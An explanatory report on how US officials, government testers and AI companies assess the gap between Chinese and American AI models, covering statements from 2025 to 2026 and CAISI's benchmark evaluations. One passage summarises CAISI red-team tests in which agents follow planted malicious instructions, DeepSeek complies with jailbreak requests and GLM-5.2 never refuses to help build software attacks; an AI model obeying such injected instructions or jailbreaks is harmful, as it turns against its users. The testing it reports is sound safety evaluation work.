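# American official and company statements on how good China's best AI models are, and how far to trust them

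## Who speaks about Chinese AI, and what they are comparing

Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American officials, government testers and AI companies have made many public statements about how good China's AI models are. They usually say how many weeks or months the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones. "Before DeepSeek, people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind," David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", told Bloomberg Television in June 2025, in an interview that The Japan Times carried.

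Assessments of how far China's AI trails America's differ. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* On 23 July the American and British governments' AI testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading American models on hacking tasks. On 31 July Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), put China six to eight months behind.

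Some of that disagreement is real, but much of it comes from people comparing different things and relying on very different amounts of evidence.

### The models and the vocabulary

The models are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text by adjusting numbers called parameters or weights. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Shen (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date, so which models qualify changes as new ones come out. Anthropic's flagship was Claude Opus 4.8 until it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in one public ranking in July, two months after Opus 4.8 had been at the frontier.

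The American company in these comparisons is nearly always Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes GPT, or Google, which makes Gemini. China has more developers than most statements about "China" suggest. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Four of the nine matter most here. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, made R1 and later V4-Pro. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) makes the GLM models, including GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model at hacking tasks in June 2026. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing company, makes Qwen.

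Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. The leading American models are closed and most of the prominent Chinese ones are open-weight, but a model can move from one category to the other. Moonshot first offered K3 only through its own service, then posted the weights eleven days later under what TechInformed describes as a custom licence. Even so, McGuire points out that K3 is too big for an ordinary laptop or desktop and has to run on advanced chips in the cloud, almost all of them from American firms.

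A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A typical example is ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and the government testers used on K3. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. ExploitBench is public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a public benchmark's questions, or even the answers, can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than skill. A held-out benchmark avoids this problem because its owner keeps the tasks private.

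Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. McGuire notes that all the frontier American companies use it to make small versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distilling another company's model against the owner's terms of service, by sending it hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and training on the replies. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this.

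### Who counts as official

Strictly defined, an official statement comes from a government body or from someone who holds public office and speaks in that role. This includes statements by the president, cabinet secretaries, White House staff, members of Congress and the government's own testers. Statements by think-tank fellows, company executives and outside advisers don't count, even if the White House often consults them.

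A statement from an official carries authority, but it may add no evidence. President Trump told the World Economic Forum in January 2026, "We're leading China by a lot"; the fact-checkers at PolitiFact concluded that the United States does lead, but not comfortably. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". Khanna (2026) credited the range to "some experts", so the estimate in this official letter comes from unnamed people outside government.

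Unlike individual members, congressional committees can run investigations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in November that lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses adopt Chinese models, and attributes much of China's "apparent progress" to capabilities extracted from American ones. The report also has a classified annex. Officials may be drawing on intelligence the public cannot see or repeating a newspaper, and outsiders often have difficulty telling which.

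The status of advisers and former officials is the easiest to mistake. In June 2025 Sacks worked in the White House, and his remarks were official. By July 2026 he had given up the title of AI czar and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory panel (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026; TNW, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"*). InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 25 July, still introduced him as Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His written comments on K3 that month are the opinion of an influential adviser who also invests in AI, and they do not commit the government. In October Trump gave the czar's role to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so the AI czar is again a government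 official.

Unlike anyone else on this list, company executives have used their own unreleased models and can see who is sending queries to their systems and how many. They also sell some of the models being compared. This is true of Chinese executives as well as American ones. Moonshot, for example, presents K3 as comparable to the best American models.

Companies' written statements deserve separate treatment from what their executives say on stage. A listed company has to describe serious competitive threats to its investors and can be taken to court if the description is materially false, so it writes cautiously and rather vaguely. A memo to a congressional committee or an agency is closer to lobbying, because the company chooses both the reader and the evidence. Neither is an official statement, even when an official later quotes it.

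### CAISI, the government's tester

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American body whose published duties include measuring Chinese models. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISI was also to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and "the state of international AI competition", and to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

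The same list tells CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work for American dominance of international AI standards. So CAISI has a stake in the competition it measures. But it shows much of its work, which counts in its favour. For K3, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), named the benchmark, gave the number of tasks and attempts, and included error bars. They also warned that their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on a single benchmark, while the estimates for other models drew on many more tasks. These details give readers far more to examine and dispute than a claim like "by a lot" does.

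Khanna's letter recounts that Collin Burns led CAISI for only four days in April 2026, and that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, with NIST's director then filling in. Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had been stopped from publishing some of its assessments, and asked Lutnick to explain. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISI's published results may therefore be only a selection of its assessments, though none of this shows that anyone altered them.

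By then the centre had been renamed again, and NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* had replaced CAISI's. Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. When the centre asked for public comment in November on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), "SI" simply meant AI and did not imply that anybody had built something superhuman. CAISI's evaluations of Moonshot's models in November 2025 and July 2026 both carry the older name, and both use "PRC model" for a model whose developer is based in the People's Republic of China.

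### Four things "behind" can mean

On 10 June 2025 Sacks told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that China was "not years and years behind us in AI" and added, "Maybe they're 3-6 months." The remark sounded like a claim about AI in general, and Alper (2025) reported it that way for Reuters in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. The White House then said that Sacks had meant Chinese AI models, and that Chinese AI chips were still one to two years behind. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* relays this correction from Reuters, and PC Gamer also reported it. In the Bloomberg interview that month, Sacks put China at most two years behind in chip design.

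By the administration's own figures, the chip gap was therefore between two and eight times as long as the model gap, and the original sentence could have referred to either. PolitiFact repeated the number in January 2026, correctly applying it to models, and Khanna's letter gave the same range fourteen months after the speech, by which time both countries had new best models.

In its broadest sense, "behind" refers to a country's overall strength in AI. Sriram Krishnan, speaking as the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, described the race as covering chips, models and applications together, and said that "the metric is market share", according to Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to see whose technology the world is using. Axios said this would be hard, especially for Chinese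 systems. By this measure, a country could be winning without having the best model. PolitiFact also interpreted Trump's "by a lot" broadly, and found the United States ahead in chips but China formidable in its workforce and electricity generation.

Most estimates in months compare only the best models that each country's companies have released. Examples include Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" and CAISI's April 2026 finding, cited by Axios, that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. Even this comparison depends on which skill is tested. K3 ranked near the top at writing code for web pages but far lower at breaking into computer networks.

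When only open-weight models are compared, the order reverses and Chinese models lead. McGuire calls K3 probably the best open-weight model from any country, and the House committee's report finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. CAISI had already made this distinction in November 2025. It judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable PRC model at its release but still behind the leading American models, and it counted a growing number of Chinese companies at the "global open-weight model frontier". UK AISI measures the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, regardless of country. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for this purpose, and both are Chinese. As long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, that gap is easily mistaken for a gap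 between countries. The two gaps would differ if a Chinese company didn't release the weights of its strongest model.

The last meaning of "behind" compares the best models inside laboratories, released or not, since companies in both countries hold models back, at least for a while. Sacks used this meaning on 23 July 2026, when he wrote on X that the gap was larger if one counted what was still in the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic were indeed working on successors to the models that K3 had just been measured against. But outsiders cannot test unreleased models, and counting them widens the gap only if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones are.

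## The view that China is weeks or a few months behind

In 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a team from the company briefed senior American officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. The company estimated that it was four to six months ahead of its rivals. DeepSeek caught up after about five months, according to The Washington Times (2025), which was reporting a June 2025 talk in Washington by Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies.

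A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The company had guessed the length of its lead about right, but Mulligan said it hadn't expected "the first AI lab that caught up with us" to be Chinese.

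This is a good starting point for the case because OpenAI made the estimate before the event, and it proved correct. Nobody can check most later figures this way. Still, the story is Mulligan's own recollection of a private briefing, and it concerns a single method. DeepSeek needed about five months to reproduce something OpenAI had already shown to be possible, which is easier than discovering it.

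### What American executives said about R1

R1 came out in January 2025. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive for its price. Neither estimated the size of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he posted about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He treated the company's two recent models separately. V3, from December 2024, was a pretrained model, meaning it had learned from a huge quantity of text with very little training on top. R1 was V3 plus a stage of reinforcement learning.

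Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 one or two months before. The gap between those dates roughly matches his estimate that V3 was "close to the performance of US models 7-10 months older". He added that Sonnet was still notably ahead on many tests and much better at real-world programming, which would make the true lag somewhat longer.

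By contrast, Amodei wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" OpenAI's o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. R1 came out only about four months after o1-preview, so the essay supports two quite different estimates of the gap, depending on which DeepSeek model one picks.

Amodei explained the shorter one by saying that reasoning training was new and still cheap. Spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could get them. He accepted that DeepSeek was close, at least in some respects, but called the situation a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on the reasoning stage and the number of chips began to matter.

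He also argued that DeepSeek's low costs were not unusual. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the previous year's American models should have cost a quarter to a third as much. V3 was also worse than those models, by a factor he generously put at two. Taken together, the two factors meant that V3 could have cost about an eighth as much and still been on trend. DeepSeek's own figure was about $6 million, against "a few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei did find it new, and geopolitically significant, that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese.

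Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took the same view of DeepSeek's costs in February. According to Fortune (2025), he said DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve" and seemed to have distilled some Western models. His judgement is about cost and does not establish the size of the gap.

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI (2025) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company wrote that America still led, but that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It rated the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model "at best on par with several US models". OpenAI did not estimate the lead in months, although it had privately given officials such an estimate the year before.

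### From "3-6 months" to "nanoseconds"

The range that most people now quote comes from David Sacks, who was a White House official when he gave it in June 2025. At a cloud-computing conference in Washington, he called the race "very close" and warned that too much regulation could let China catch up with or overtake the US, according to Reuters' *China nearly on par with US in AI, Trump official warns*. In a Bloomberg interview that The Japan Times carried, he said DeepSeek had shown that Chinese models were "only months behind".

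Sacks qualified his range with "maybe" and cited no test to support it. The range is plausible for R1, which came out about four months after o1-preview. It is less consistent with Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for V3, but the two men may have had different DeepSeek models in mind.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has given the smallest estimate of China's lag. In 2025 he said on the BG2 podcast that China was "nanoseconds behind" in AI technology and chipmaking, as PC Gamer reported. On 5 November he went further and told the *Financial Times*, "China is going to win the AI race." Later that day he softened this in a statement quoted in Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025): "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI."

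Huang's "nanoseconds" conveys how urgent he thinks the matter is, but it doesn't help in deciding whether China is four months behind or eight. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chip technology, which can't be true if China is also nanoseconds behind in chipmaking. In November he was complaining that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidised energy, and in the December remarks he was warning against complacency. His company also wants to compete in the Chinese market.

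In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated Sacks's range, telling a *Wall Street Journal* event in Washington that American AI was three to six months ahead, according to Laura Curtis in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. Sacks had used the figure as a warning, but Bessent used it to reassure. He dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up fast and pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that only a few chosen organisations could use it. He called it a "step function change" and said that after a jump like that "it's very difficult to catch up".

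If the range was right both times, Chinese companies kept pace with ten months of rapid American progress but didn't narrow the gap. Or "three to six months" may simply have become officials' stock answer. By late May Bessent had changed his tone, telling a White House briefing that China was second and "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. The two remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because six months can be a substantial lead when models improve as quickly as Bessent thinks they do.

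### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The timing was probably no coincidence, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes the model as the first open one of its size, with 2.8 trillion parameters. To reduce the computation needed for each word, Moonshot split much of the model into 896 "experts", and the system picks 16 at each step. K3 works with images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once.

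Within a day K3 was first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, which American models had always led. Front-end coding is building the part of a website or app that users see. Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives the scores as 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5. The 44-point lead is real but narrow, since on Arena's Elo scale it means winning about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and finished above the standard version of Opus 4.8.

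The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". K3 scored 57, third behind Fable 5 (60) and Sol (59), TNW reported.

Moonshot's own results are closer to the index than to the coding contest. The company wrote that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Fable 5 and Sol. It also listed a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two among K3's limitations. McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that Moonshot claims K3 is comparable to the best American models, but Moonshot claimed less than that in its post. Companies have good reason to hide weaknesses at a launch, so Moonshot's admission that K3 trails is more believable than most of what it wrote that day.

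| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| FrontierSWE (coding) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| SWE Marathon (coding) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1,668 | 1,760 | 1,748 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

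All the rows below the first come from Moonshot's launch table. The case for near-parity is strongest in coding. On the table's eight coding tests, K3 beat both American models on two, lost to both on one and scored between them on the other five. K3 was well behind both on professional work and ten points behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Moonshot also wrote that K3 was "consistently outperforming other tested models", meaning the older ones such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Its table doesn't fully support this. Opus 4.8 beat K3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and both older models beat it on Toolathlon and APEX-Agents, which test whether a model can carry out long jobs with software tools.

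One of Moonshot's experiments bears on how fast the company might catch up. It asked several models to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's arithmetic on a chip. Each model had up to 24 hours to work on four tasks in an identical test environment. K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and did much better than Sol, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot also said that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel work in the last stages of development. The only evidence for this is Moonshot's word, but if it is true, K3 was already helping to build itself, as American companies say their models do.

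Much of the excitement about R1 was about its price, but the case that K3 is near the frontier rests mostly on its quality. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. Bank of America analysts quoted by Newsday called that the highest price yet for a Chinese model, though still half the price of Sol. But The Decoder put K3's cost per task at about $0.94, much the same as Sol's, so K3 must use about twice as many tokens. K3 therefore lacks the price advantage over Sol that R1 had over o1, although it still costs about half as much per task as Opus 4.8.

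### How months became weeks

Until K3, according to Axios, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. On 22 July Vincent Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". Chow had the longer history in view. When Washington first restricted chip exports in October 2022, some experts had put America three years or more ahead. R1 brought that down to months, and now new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had brought it down again. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses.)

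The reasoning behind "weeks" is simple. The model that K3 overtook in Arena's text ranking, Opus 4.8, had been Anthropic's best only weeks before.

This count starts when the American model lost its place at the top. Counting from Opus 4.8's release would give a longer gap and would be closer to Amodei's method of comparing the dates on which companies trained their models. The original count also assumes that K3 had caught up with Opus 4.8, which it had in Arena's voting and on most, but not all, of Moonshot's tests. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had written of "a matter of weeks", was less sure when Chow spoke to him. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," he said.

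"This is concerning," Sacks, by now an outside adviser, wrote on his personal X account the day after the launch. It was the first time a Chinese model had led the front-end coding ranking, and he said K3 was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other tests. He blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, Axios reported. He did not give a new estimate of how many months behind China was. In a separate statement to Axios, he said he believed the United States would win if it kept to the president's approach. Within a week he argued that unreleased American models made the gap larger than it looked.

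Anthropic had already acknowledged that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap before anyone had K3 as a reason to. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Nayan Seth, 2026) reported the statement on the day of the launch. Anthropic attributed the trend to unauthorised distillation, an explanation that is disputed. Sacks agreed that the gap was closing quickly, although he and Anthropic wanted nearly opposite things from the government.

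Others in the industry were split. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year". Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the software company Mozilla, told Axios that the American labs were "clearly worried", and argued that their chiefs would hardly lobby Washington against open-weight models if they didn't see them as serious competition. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek the year before. Axios cautioned on launch day that K3 had been available for only hours, and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work.

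The models that companies choose to build on are another kind of evidence, one that doesn't depend on anyone's test. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged that it based one of its top products on K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. Anysphere needed a model whose weights it could alter, which ruled out the best American models because they are closed. Its choice therefore shows that K2.5 was good enough to build on, but not how it compared with Claude or GPT.

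The first cabinet member to respond publicly was Treasury Secretary Bessent, who threatened sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported the threat on 21 July, five days after the launch and less than two months after he had described China as trailing substantially. The threat suggests that he took the Chinese companies seriously as competitors, but it is not an estimate of how good their models are.

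### Estimates since the summer

The usual estimate did not stay at "weeks". The closest thing to a new official figure that summer was the old range of three to six months, which Ro Khanna gave in his August letter. In late September, Dustin Volz and Cade Metz wrote in the *New York Times* that Western experts generally put the United States about six months ahead in leading models (*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, 2026).

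Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser until January 2025, made a similar assessment at Harvard on 5 October, saying the United States still had "a material lead at the frontier" of "somewhere in the order of six months or so". The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) also reports that he credited the lead mostly to chips. China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, he said, but smuggling and the use of computers abroad bring its effective share closer to 40%.

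Sullivan's account, unlike Sacks's, explains how China could be only a "few months" behind. If Chinese companies can get ten times as much computing power as their own factories supply, it is less surprising that they stay close. The account also implies that policy could change the gap, since stopping the smuggling and remote access should widen it. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, when he wrote that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

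Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology competition, shared the stage with Sullivan. He agreed that America was ahead in frontier models but described the race as increasingly "neck and neck". He may have been thinking of more than the models themselves, since most of what he said next was about how China typically scales up a technology and sells it cheaply around the world, as it had with 5G, drones and solar panels.

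The most recent figure comes from Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. On 6 December he told CNN that China was about seven months behind the American frontier labs, while explaining why he regards the sale of Nvidia's chips to China as a national security scandal, according to IANS's *Pottinger* (2026). Like Khanna, he was repeating somebody else's number, saying "I usually hear the figure seven months." That is a month beyond the top of Sacks's range, and within the six to eight months that McGuire gave in July as evidence that America was still comfortably ahead.

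## The view that the United States keeps a clear lead

McGuire's figure of six to eight months is close to what the American government has measured. Between September 2025 and July 2026 CAISI published four general evaluations of Chinese models, covering science, mathematics and programming as well as hacking. American models did better overall in all four. These evaluations are the best evidence for a clear American lead, because CAISI ran the tests itself and the Chinese companies didn't choose them. But each time CAISI also gave the Chinese models credit for something, which officials who talked about American dominance tended to leave out.

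### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish assessments of frontier Chinese models, and the first, of DeepSeek, appeared on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

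The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also did about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance tests while costing 35% less on average, which was more surprising given DeepSeek R1's reputation for being cheap.

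Several of the most striking numbers mainly measured security rather than ability. CAISI set up the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on American frontier models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to ignore its rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. A bank would have good reason to avoid such a model, but these results don't show how far behind DeepSeek was in ability, because a model can be easy to trick and still be very good at mathematics.

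NIST did not announce how many months behind the Chinese models were, and the gap can't be worked out from the comparison. GPT-5 was less than two months old at the time. A model that lost to it could have been three months behind or a year behind.

In this first evaluation, NIST mostly acknowledged DeepSeek's popularity. It called DeepSeek a leading developer and reported that downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The scores, which CAISI set out in a table that December, showed other strengths. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on six of the eight tests listed and lost only on the two hacking tests. DeepSeek had also improved quickly. On a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, R1 scored 25% and V3.1, released the same year, scored 55%. Opus 4 scored 67%.

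That table accompanied the second evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI tested the model in November 2025, compared it with GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, and published the results on 12 December. K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model up to then, but it still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software engineering, and CAISI was already calling those two "older models". The table didn't include any newer American model, so the gap with the best American models at the time was probably larger than the table shows.

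CAISI described K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits most of the results in the table, but on one of the two hacking tests the score rose by 14 percentage points. K2 Thinking also beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests and GPT-5 on one, a mathematics competition. CAISI took the release as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI industry. But the model was not widely used. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

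### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

CAISI estimated the size of the gap in its next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. It ran nine benchmarks, two of them held-out, in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The American models in the main table were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. A statistical estimate drawn from all the tests placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about that far behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

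On the scale CAISI used, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. That figure is a better argument for a clear American lead than the estimate of the lead in months.

V4 Pro's lag varied by subject. It scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests. It did much worse on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 beat it on eight of the nine tests and tied with it on the ninth. A company that wants answers to hard science questions would therefore notice the lag much less than one that wants software written.

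CAISI acknowledged that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and that it was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek more expensive, so the company had moved from behind to slightly ahead on cost in about seven months.

The significance of this comparison depends on how CAISI chose the American model. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI rated its overall ability slightly below V4 Pro's, so the match is reasonable, but GPT-5.4 mini is a small model and was the only American one in the comparison.

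The two models' list prices also partly explain why the result varied from test to test. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for fresh input, but less for output and only about a fifth as much for input that the system had already processed and stored, so which model is cheaper depends on the job. CAISI calculated the cost of whole tasks, which is better than comparing price lists, and counted only tasks that both models solved. For technical reasons, it excluded the two held-out benchmarks from the cost comparison. The finding that V4 Pro is cheaper therefore comes entirely from public tests, on which DeepSeek may have had an advantage.

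### GLM-5.2 and a shorter gap

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, describes the model as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. This is higher praise than CAISI had given V4 Pro, because it compares GLM-5.2 with open-weight models from every country.

CAISI again ran nine benchmarks, comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Measured from those dates to GLM-5.2's release, the lag is about six months overall and four months in hacking. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

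GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek, which had lost badly to the American models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, and none worked on GLM-5.2. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system designed for it, though not as long as the closed American models. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and never refused to help develop a working software attack.

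| Chinese model | When CAISI published | American models compared | American model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | No match announced |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | No match announced |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | GPT-5, about 8 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | GPT-5.2, about 6 months older; in hacking Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |

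The scores give little support for reading the last two rows as a two-month Chinese gain on America between May and July. CAISI listed GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro side by side, and their scores were within about two percentage points of each other on all seven tests outside hacking. V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was clearly better only on the one hacking test for which both had a score, and CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score there from a sample of the tasks.

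The tests had also changed. The May evaluation gave equal weight to five fields, including abstract reasoning, in which V4 Pro did badly. CAISI dropped abstract reasoning from the July evaluation and added a second hacking test. These changes probably account for some of the improvement from eight months to six. The figures are still useful as a range. By CAISI's measurements, the best Chinese models of spring and early summer 2026 were roughly six to eight months behind overall, and somewhat less in hacking.

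### No general evaluation since July

CAISI (2026) posted its summary of the GLM-5.2 results on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. The centre appears not to have published a general evaluation of a Chinese model since then. It tested K3 only on hacking, in the joint exercise with the British. NIST's newest notices include a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things and advice on handling incidents during training and testing, neither of which compares countries.

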